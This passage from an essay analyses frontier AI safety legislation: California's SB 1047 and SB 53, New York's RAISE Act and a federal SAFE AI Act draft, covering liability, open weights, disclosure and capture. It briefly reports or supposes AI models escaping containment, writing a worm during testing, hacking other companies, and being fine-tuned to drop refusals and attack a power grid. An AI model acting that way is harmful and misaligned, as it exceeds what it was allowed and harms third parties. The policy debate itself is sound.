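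Waiting is more dangerous when nobody can reverse a mistake. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open-weight model that people use on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbid this, but the weights are public and nobody can recall them. If a future open-weight model could help someone make a weapon, the developer would have to test it before release for the test to do much good.

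Encode (2025) and other groups compared AI to social media when they urged Newsom to sign SB 53, arguing that policymakers fifteen years earlier had failed to see what social media would do to young people. This comparison is weaker than Bengio's because, although it shows that delay can do harm, a legislator who wrote a social media law back then might well have regulated the wrong thing. Policy researchers call the choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting until it may be too late the "evidence dilemma".

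### The race between developers

Bores explained the third step with two imaginary companies. Company A tests a model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. Company A then tests its next model for three months, and later models for two months and then one. Neither company wants its model to hurt anyone, but each loses business if it is more careful than the other. Bengio similarly told TIME magazine that he doubted companies would solve these problems on their own while racing for market share.

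A law can end such a race by setting the same minimum for everyone. But the minimum has to cover whatever the companies are cutting, which in Bores's example is testing time. His own list of the RAISE Act's duties includes no minimum testing period, so Company B could write a plan with three months of testing and obey the law. The act's original bar on unsafe releases might not have stopped B either, because a rushed test is less likely to find the danger that would block the launch. Hochul's rewrite then removed the bar. Publicity is the only remaining pressure on B, and it may embarrass the company into testing for longer if people read its plan.

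Anthropic's reason for backing SB 53 suits that law better. Anthropic (2025) warned that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A candid risk report takes staff time and can put customers off, and a rival that publishes nothing avoids both problems. If every developer has to publish, none can gain an advantage by disclosing less. However, the promised benefit is smaller than in Bores's argument, since a developer can describe a dangerous model honestly and release it anyway.

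Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because a legal duty to do what it already did would mostly burden more secretive rivals. But it also asked for rules that would have given it more work, such as requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and letting regulators update the requirements.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because its "precise tests" would quickly have gone out of date. Lawrence Lessig said the bill left the contents of the safety protocols to developers. The final text supports Lessig's description, though Amodei may have had an earlier version in mind.

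### What a law adds to a promise

By the summer of 2024, most leading developers had made safety commitments at the White House or at a summit in Seoul. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill merely formalised these promises, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

Advocates cited the commitments as proof that the duties would be cheap, since companies had already agreed to do the work, but also warned that companies could not be trusted to do it. These claims seem to conflict. Lessig wrote that some existing safety guidelines were inadequate, and that whistleblowers had revealed companies ignoring their own. If he was right, both claims can hold, because a law would cost little to developers that already follow adequate guidelines and would mostly burden the others.

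Bengio objected to letting companies "grade their own homework", but in the same article he praised SB 1047 for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. The bill partly addressed his objection by requiring annual audits and allowing the Attorney General to sue, so outsiders could check those assessments. His objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which doesn't require audits. SB 53 does protect employees who report violations, a measure the professors had singled out for praise in SB 1047.

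### Whether developers can do the work

The employees thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Feasibility matters because a duty to test would achieve little if nobody knew how to test.

Some signatories were well placed to judge, including Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI smarter than people, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signatures, including 37 from employees of companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 publicly contradicted their employers, so their support is hard to attribute to career interest. However, the signatories were a small, self-selected group, so their statement does not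 show what most AI researchers believed.

The employees did not address how reliable the tests are. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds nothing proves much less, because the testers may not have prompted the model in the right way. Advocates can reply that SB 1047 required reasonable care, not certainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. He wrote that developers would need reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, and would not have to predict every use of a model.

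### Bengio's reply to Fei-Fei Li

Li (2024) argued in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that SB 1047 would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She thought its "kill switch" would frighten programmers away from open-source projects and leave universities without models to study. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

Bengio answered Li in *Fortune* nine days after the magazine published her article. Both had ties to the dispute. TIME reported that Li's new start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article.

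Bengio was most convincing on the kill switch. He pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Nothing in the bill would have made programmers lose software they had already downloaded, as Li had worried it might.

Bengio was less reassuring about open-weight models in general. He called the policy problem complex, and wrote that for models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would take more than terms of service that banned illegal use. So Li was right that the bill might discourage some open releases, but Bengio thought some of them should be discouraged. He thought a democratic process should decide which risks were acceptable, rather than leaving the decision to the most reckless or overconfident company.

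On start-ups and innovation, he pointed to the $100 million threshold, which few small companies would ever reach. Li had anticipated this answer. She wrote that university models fell below the threshold at the time, but might not if governments gave academics the computing power she thought they needed. Bengio did not reply to this, or to her complaint about bias and deepfakes. When members of Congress raised the same complaint, Lessig replied that a bill about wildfires is no worse for leaving out floods.

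Li and Bengio both wanted good national rules. Bengio argued that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked. In their letter, the professors gave another reason: the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending "Chevron deference", the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Li, a prominent critic of the first bill, later helped shape the second, SB 53, by leading Newsom's working group with two colleagues. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener noted her leadership of the group when it promoted SB 53.

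### Aircraft, medicines and data breaches

Bengio asked why AI should be an exception when nobody lets makers of medicines, aircraft or food vouch for the safety of their own products. The professors made the same comparison and cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation.

The drug and aviation industries had accidents to learn from. The drug thalidomide caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents the scandal as the event that showed the need for strict drug regulation. The paper also credits regulation with helping to improve aviation safety more than a thousandfold. Investigators could work out why an aircraft had crashed, and regulators could then require a fix. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so legislators have to guess which precautions would prevent one.

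The older industries also agree more about what to measure. A drug trial has a clinical endpoint, such as survival after five years, and an aircraft has to meet an airworthiness standard. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested, and capabilities change so fast that an audit before release has to assess something that keeps changing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends the documentation and outside checks used for aviation software as a model for AI, but cautions that AI may gain abilities nobody foresaw and can be dangerous while its developer is still building it.

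One of the mismatches supports the advocates' case. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that accidents with aircraft and test reactors usually do local damage, and instead compares AI with toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, which can spread quickly and are hard to clean up. If AI resembles a pesticide more than an aircraft, waiting for the first accident before writing the rules would risk widespread harm that is hard to undo.

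Taken literally, the comparison also supports much stricter rules than SB 1047's. American regulators must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and a new aircraft needs a certificate even for test flights. These are forms of licensing, whereas the professors emphasised that SB 1047 had none and called the bill "remarkably light-touch". Advocates who use the comparison must either explain why a dangerous model needs less control than a new medicine or aircraft, or accept that the government should have stronger powers.

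Bores compared the RAISE Act to New York's data security laws. The state has had cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions since 2017, and its SHIELD Act of 2019 imposed security duties on any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies must run a security programme, document it and report breaches, a structure much like the RAISE Act's. Bores observed that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware as a result. The professors had similarly predicted that no large AI company would abandon California, because it was the world's fifth-largest economy.

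Wall Street did not leave, which is reasonable evidence that such duties do not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that they prevent harm. Bores mentioned the Attorney General's settlements and lawsuits, but gave no figures for breaches before and after the laws. Breaches are also common, so security staff have a good idea of which defences work. A penalty for one breach can help prevent the next, but a law against catastrophes has to work the first time.

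### "Science fiction" and the cost of complying

Some investors dismissed the dangers SB 1047 addressed as science fiction. When the Assembly passed the bill, the trade group Chamber of Progress likewise accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress' *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024)). The professors answered that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them.

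That is a good answer for liability alone, but SB 1047 would also have required safety measures. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024) argued for strict liability, under which developers would pay for any harm their models caused, however careful they had been. Legal fees aside, a developer whose models hurt nobody would pay nothing under that rule. SB 1047 would have made developers write protocols, run tests, keep records and hire auditors even if the danger was imaginary.

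In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how much work it would take to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The method is rough and Rinehart opposed the bill, but compliance would certainly take some work.

Advocates make a stronger case when they compare this cost with the danger. If an hour of compliance work costs $200, Rinehart's range comes to between $214,000 and $562,000. The work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster in the first year by between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points. Delayed launches would raise the cost, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a critic who accepts this way of counting can't just call the scenarios science fiction, but has to argue that the risk is tiny, that the duties would barely reduce it, or that the hidden costs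 are large.

The largest developers are also badly placed to make the charge. Lessig pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill while saying they believed their own models might soon pose such risks.

### Sandwich shops and negligence law

The professors also complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. When Russell repeated the line in support of SB 53, he changed "regulations" to "legal requirements". This made the claim harder to defend because it leaves out tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation.

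Tort law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains. In one of its examples, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. The developer might well have to pay for the damage even without an AI statute, though courts have decided few if any such cases. Three weeks after signing the professors' letter, Lessig wrote that this duty existed independently of SB 1047.

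But customers can also sue sandwich shops, and health inspectors still check their kitchens. The advocates' point holds if they restate it as a claim that legislators have not considered the threat of lawsuits sufficient for most dangerous businesses. There are particular reasons to doubt that this threat is sufficient when the risk is a catastrophe.

The possibility of bankruptcy weakens a company's financial incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $5 billion. But the company cannot pay out more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

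Lawsuits are also slow, and it can be hard to prove what caused the harm. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The companies keenest to release a model may also be those that most underestimate its danger, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues liken to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The prospect of a lawsuit will not deter a company that expects no harm, but a statute can require precautions from every developer, whatever it thinks of the risk.

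Liability can even make matters worse. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates records that may later help a plaintiff prove negligence, so it has a reason not to look too hard. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this especially disturbing because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He also warns that a company already facing ruinous damages might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay them. A legal duty to test and report would at least make it harder for developers to choose not to know. It could also help injured people in court, since judges treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

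Ramakrishnan's own position has changed. In May 2024, he and his co-authors wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose between them. That September, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on tort instead. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation in advance was urgent. He wants independent private firms or officials to have the legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. Of the three state laws, Illinois's comes closest to this because of its audits.

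## The case against regulating the model itself

Many opponents of these bills accept that people will do serious harm with AI, but they want the law to regulate how people use models, not how companies build them. A use-based rule would prohibit a bank from rejecting borrowers because of their race, whether its staff relied on a language model, a spreadsheet or their own judgment. A model-based rule, such as the one in SB 1047, imposes duties on a company for training a certain kind of model, even before anyone uses it.

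In 2024 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, compared AI to the electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Regulators can write sensible safety rules for dialysis machines because they know what the machines are for and what can go wrong. They can't do the same for every future use of a motor, and a manufacturer that was held liable for bombs that used its motors might stop selling motors to hospitals.

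This argument works well when the user is easy to find, can pay for the damage and fears punishment. Banks and hospitals fit that description, but a person who wants to release a pathogen does not. Governments already restrict some general-purpose goods for this reason. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser, and terrorists have used it in bombs. Bombing is a crime everywhere, but many countries also control who can buy the chemical. Whether a frontier model is more like the motor or the fertiliser depends on how much it would help someone who wants to release a pathogen.

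Even drafts sympathetic to the use-based view put some duties on developers. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes a White House executive order, the draft Great American AI Act and a state's rewrite of its law as all concluding in June 2026 that the law should regulate how people use AI and leave development to developers. That description only loosely fits the congressional draft, which would have barred states from regulating model development for three years but also contained transparency mandates, as the Cato Institute pointed out. The policy analyst Dean Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft statute meant to head off "precautionary AI regulations" and strengthen the common law, also starts with transparency for frontier systems.

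### Who holds this view, and why

Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups, many of which build products on models that other companies trained. They want those models to be plentiful, cheap and free to modify. Some of their start-ups may also want to train large models one day, so a duty on today's largest developers could later raise those start-ups' costs.

Trade associations have been more flexible. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet offered to drop their opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it. They objected more to its terms than to the idea of regulating developers.

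Free-market think tanks object to the idea of regulating the model itself. Before SB 1047 was amended in August 2024, the International Center for Law & Economics, the R Street Institute and others wrote to California's legislators that the bill applied the "precautionary principle", which requires a developer to show that a technology is safe before using it.

Open-source developers are most concerned about their lack of control. Anyone can copy and change the software they publish, so they cannot supervise the people who use it. The AI Alliance represents this group, though some of its members are very large companies.

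The best-known researchers on this side had different reasons. Fei-Fei Li worried mostly about universities and open collaboration, and was willing to help design a narrower law. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that holding developers liable for bad products built on their technology would stop its development. He also considered the fear that AI might wipe out humanity badly mistaken, so he saw great harm in the bill and almost no benefit. Ng wanted to keep the technology available to people who build applications. Like Li, both men had a stake in the outcome, since LeCun's employer published the weights of its Llama models and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies.

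### Uses that nobody foresees

The AI Alliance (2025) objected that the RAISE Act would make developers account for "an indefinite range of downstream uses". Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, draws on a related argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that safety is not a property of the model alone. For example, a phishing email that asks someone to open an attached invoice can have the same wording as a real supplier's email, so a model that writes it cannot distinguish the two. The recipient's email provider is much better placed to stop the fraud because it can inspect the attachment and see that the sender wrote to ten thousand strangers.

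The argument is weaker when the output is dangerous no matter who asks for it, as with a working recipe for making a virus more contagious. SB 1047 and its successors focus on a short list of such dangers. The think tanks overstated the requirement when they complained that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Even the version they were criticising required only "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks.

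Events in 2026 gave supporters of model-based rules a better reply. When her office announced the SAFE AI Act, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. No customer had misused these models. A use-based law could still cover such a break-in by treating the developer as the user, and anyone who consistently favors regulating only use should accept that. But that law would apply only after the break-in, while a duty to contain a model during testing applies earlier and is a rule about development.

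A bipartisan group of senators wants both developers and users to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses an advanced model, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Such liability would let companies choose their own precautions, which answers the objection to rigid rules but not the objection to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models.

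### Open weights after release

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for abuse, ban a customer, improve its filters or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot do any of this with copies of a model whose weights it has published. If the law requires continued supervision, a cautious developer will stop publishing weights. The AI Alliance predicted that the RAISE Act would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It expected developers of free models to forbid New York companies to use them, which would leave those companies to pay for alternatives or use older models.

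Academic and safety research would suffer too. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because a commercial service normally returns only answers. With the weights, they can record the activity inside the model, change part of it and see how the answer changes. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model. The think tanks warned that SB 1047 would hold back this research by gradually phasing out open models near the frontier. Developers could give selected academics private access instead, but they would then be choosing who could examine and criticize their models.

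The dispute became national in July 2026, amid talk of federal limits on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the industry, noted that the American military and federal agencies now run open-source software. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia and Palantir. Nine days after the letter's date, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signatories pointed out that people can also breach or misuse closed models. They were right, but publishing a model deliberately gives it to everyone, whereas a breach is an accident that good security can prevent.

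Competition with China strengthens the case for openness. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as the global default for developers who want to download and modify a model. If American law discourages open releases, those developers will probably use Chinese models, whose safety rules the institute considers easier to bypass. The institute proposes giving American companies legal room to cooperate against threats such as theft. In return, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal is meant to increase openness, but it includes the pre-release testing that opponents of SB 1047 had resisted.

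Slater wants a developer's duties to depend on what it actually knows and controls. He cites California's age-verification law for operating systems, which made sense for Apple or Microsoft but not for volunteers maintaining a version of Linux. After open-source groups complained, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, modify and redistribute it.

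That exemption weakens the law only a little, because most consumers use commercial operating systems, which the law still covers. An exemption for open-weight frontier models would weaken it more, because it would cover exactly the models whose developers cannot correct a mistake after release. Slater's principle is still useful for deciding when a duty should apply. A developer has full control of a model until it publishes the weights, so his principle is compatible with a duty to test the model before then, but not with a duty to police the copies afterwards.

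### When a stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a large developer spends $300 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, then sets it to attack a power grid. The model works without supervision and does $2 billion of damage.

The stranger has committed serious crimes and owes the victims compensation under any of these laws, but almost certainly can't pay $2 billion. The victims could also sue the developer for negligence. The developer would argue that the stranger's crime relieves it of responsibility, and the victims would answer that the crime was foreseeable. The three AI laws differ in what they add to this.

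Under SB 1047 as amended in August 2024, the stranger would have had no duties as a developer, because they had spent far less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care, before release, to stop the model and modified copies of it from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and to make such harm traceable to the model as far as reasonably possible. If the developer had never tested what happened when someone trained the refusals away, the Attorney General could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation, a tenth of the computing cost. A developer that had tested properly and reasonably judged the risk to be low would have had a good defence.

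In August 2024, Reason magazine described SB 1047 as holding developers liable for other people's modifications and misuse. That description omits that a developer would have been liable only if it had failed in its own duties, and that its duty of care covered only critical harm. But the magazine had a point about incentives. Fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, so if a model can do great harm without them, reasonable care may require keeping the weights private. The bill would have allowed open releases in general and probably stopped the dangerous ones. Its effect on openness would have depended on how many frontier models are dangerous.

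SB 53 requires much less of the developer. The stranger used too little computing power to count as a frontier developer under the law. The developer must publish its protocol, follow it and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer promised in its protocol to test the model with its refusals removed and skipped the test, the state could seek up to $1 million. If the protocol never mentioned fine-tuning, the developer might owe nothing under SB 53, even though the damage was enormous. If the stranger had directed each step of the attack, it would probably have fallen outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

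The December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government safety standards, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The developer in this example might therefore never have published the weights. If it had, a further rule would make it liable for unintended actions its model took against third parties.

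Critics say the draft would end open-weight release. Under the liability rule, that follows only if "unintended" means that the developer did not intend the action. The developer would then be liable for the stranger's attack and for every similar attack by anyone who downloads the weights. Few companies would accept that risk, and few insurers would cover it. If "unintended" instead means that nobody intended the action, the rule would cover a model that breaks into a company while doing harmless work, but not a model that a criminal used to attack the power grid. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether a developer is liable for copies that someone else has altered.

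The safety standards might restrict open models more than the liability rule would. A capable open model would find it very hard to meet a standard that required safeguards to survive fine-tuning. Weaker models would still pass if the test were instead whether a model could do serious damage without its safeguards.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Opponents also complain that nobody can tell in advance what these laws require. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the version passed in June 2025 did not define "unreasonable risk" with examples, measurements or probabilities, which left the Attorney General to decide which companies to punish. An official with this much discretion could target an unpopular company and leave its rivals alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

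The foundation's commentary gets some details wrong. It gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people seriously hurt, when the number was 100. It also exaggerates the Attorney General's power. The Attorney General can sue, but a judge decides whether the company broke the law. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to doctors, drivers and manufacturers for generations without a statute listing every precaution.

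A surgeon accused of negligence can point to textbooks, professional guidelines and thousands of earlier cases, while a frontier developer has a few years of company policies and almost no court decisions. The first company to be sued would learn what the standard was only when a court ruled against it. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem a little by letting courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol and by limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger.

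Legislators can be more precise, but each way of doing so has a drawback. SB 53 makes the developer's published protocol the standard, which is fairly clear but lets a developer choose an easy one. A list of required tests would be clear and demanding but might be out of date within a year. The SAFE AI Act draft would have officials set and revise standards, which gives the executive branch even more of the power that the Reason Foundation wants to limit. Critics who call a law both too vague and too rigid have to say which fault they would prefer.

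### Rules written with the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large AI companies could benefit from safety laws because they can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller rivals can't. They can also ask for rules that match what they already do. A company that sells access to closed models would also gain if the law drove free ones off the market.

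Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name only while wanting to forbid what makes open models useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all missing from the first version of the July letter on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not. Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in restricting open models, but that does not show that its safety concerns are insincere or wrong. Bengio, who has no closed model to sell, has similar concerns about open ones.

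The history of SB 1047 does not fit well with the argument that regulation protects large AI developers from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and its size thresholds exempted most small companies. The think tanks also objected that it would cover a company that spent heavily to reach the frontier, while a rival that trained an equally good model more cheaply six months later might escape. If that happened, the law would burden the leaders and help the firms behind them.

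Large companies have had more success in weakening laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Hashim similarly criticized the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law. He also feared that passing a weak bill would use up Congress's willingness to act. Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

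This second kind of capture is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but not a reason to have no rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 drew that conclusion when they asked for government standards, arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted" with the job. Some risk of capture would remain, because officials would still need technical advice and much of the expertise is inside the companies.

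### Forced disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as to silence them. A company might therefore argue that California and New York cannot make it publish its views on how dangerous its models are. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion on a disputed subject, and the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is disputed.

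No court appears to have ruled on this objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest appeals court decisions concern two other California laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, found that requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material probably violated the First Amendment. It reached this conclusion even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

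These rulings help the companies, because SB 53 also makes them assess a danger and explain their reasoning. The state can answer that the two earlier laws concerned what other people were lawfully saying online, and that the judges worried about indirect censorship. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon is closer to a test of whether a car's brakes work. On that view, incident reports and test results would be the easiest parts of SB 53 to defend, since they are mostly factual. The duty to explain why a remaining risk is acceptable would be harder to defend, because the explanation is an opinion. The Cato Institute raised free expression in its review of the Great American AI Act but left the analysis for later work.

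### Harms already happening

Some AI ethics researchers object for a different reason. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that talk of hypothetical future dangers left out the harm AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the spread of synthetic media. On this view, a law about catastrophes lets companies appear responsible while they continue to cause ordinary harms.

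Industry groups have sometimes used a similar argument, but Gebru and her colleagues wanted developers to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. That is a model-based duty, and in some respects it demands more than SB 53. They object to the choice of which harms to regulate, so their argument gives little support to people who want to leave developers alone.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential dangers from AI crowds out concern about immediate harms, using survey experiments with the public published in 2025. People who read about existential dangers became more worried about them, but remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may be different because they have limited time and staff. In 2024, however, California's legislature passed both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and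 more than a dozen other AI bills that he signed, including several on deepfakes.

Consumer groups and groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk both signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, so the two causes can cooperate to some extent. But the signatories left stronger protections for children who use chatbots out of their minimum demands. They listed those protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". An ethics researcher could fairly cite these priorities as an example of the problem.

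## The case for disclosure first, and for one national rule

Many of the legislators and governors who dealt with these bills accepted that frontier models could become dangerous, but rejected or weakened the duties that advocates proposed. Some thought nobody yet knew enough to say what developers must do, so the law should begin by making them disclose what they know. Others thought Congress, rather than the states, should write the rules. A person can hold either view without the other, and Newsom held the first but rejected the second when he vetoed SB 1047.

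### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He objected to the bill's criteria for selecting which models to cover.

He thought size was a poor guide to danger. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a reason to cover more models, but it does little to show that legislators should exempt the largest ones.

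Newsom's case against a compute threshold grew stronger after the veto. Developers improved their models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. His own working group later cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that a given level of performance took less compute than before. Yet Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He might have accepted it the second time because a rough threshold does less damage when it only determines who must publish a plan than when it determines who may release a model.

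Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Like the wider case for regulating uses, this objection applies better to harms such as unfair loan refusals than to SB 1047's short list of catastrophes. The bill would also have required the developer to test the model itself, not each basic use of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill, which would also have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

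Newsom agreed with Wiener that a state could act by itself. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He also disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI.

### The working group and the evidence dilemma

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to prepare a report to help develop guardrails for generative AI that would minimise material risks. They were Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group released a draft in March 2025, took comments and published the final version on June 17. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had campaigned for the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts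 that safety is a property of a model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report that Bengio led. The dilemma is that a government that acts on thin evidence may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if it waits for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm, for instance because models' abilities have suddenly jumped.

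The dilemma was harder for some dangers than for others. Solid evidence already showed that people used AI to run scams and to make sexual images of others without their consent, and that models could be biased. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought such harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

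Bommasani and colleagues thought legislators could act before anyone was injured. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode, and tests, simulations and the history of other technologies can also inform a law. But they wanted legislators to ask how much danger a model adds beyond older tools such as search engines, which is very little if the model only repeats a textbook.

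They recommended laws that would produce more evidence. Much of the report's own evidence that biological dangers had grown since the veto came from the developers, which shows why such laws might be useful. OpenAI had disclosed that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No California law required either company to publish these findings, and both could have stopped doing so.

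### Trust but verify

The working group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should rely on their expertise, but outsiders should be able to check the developers' claims.

Major AI developers still left much undisclosed in 2024. That year's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 of them on how much they published. They averaged 31 percent on measures to reduce risk and 15 percent on the effects of their models after release. The working group wanted more public information about safety practices, security and pre-release testing. To help outsiders check this information, it recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving legal protection to independent researchers who test models. It also proposed a system for reporting harm that occurs after a model's release.

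The argument for verification came from the history of the tobacco industry. By the 1950s, strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, the companies emphasised doubt and funded organisations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single sentence on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that sentence and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota.

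Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure is not enough when a company can distort the evidence, so someone independent has to check it. They found a similar pattern among oil companies, which stressed uncertainty in public while their internal models predicted global warming fairly well. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of having the same motives.

The tobacco case also shows a risk of starting with disclosure, because cigarette companies delayed regulation by asking for more research. A legislature that starts with disclosure could guard against such delay by deciding in advance what findings would justify stricter rules, but SB 53 does not specify any.

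### How disclosure could lead to rules

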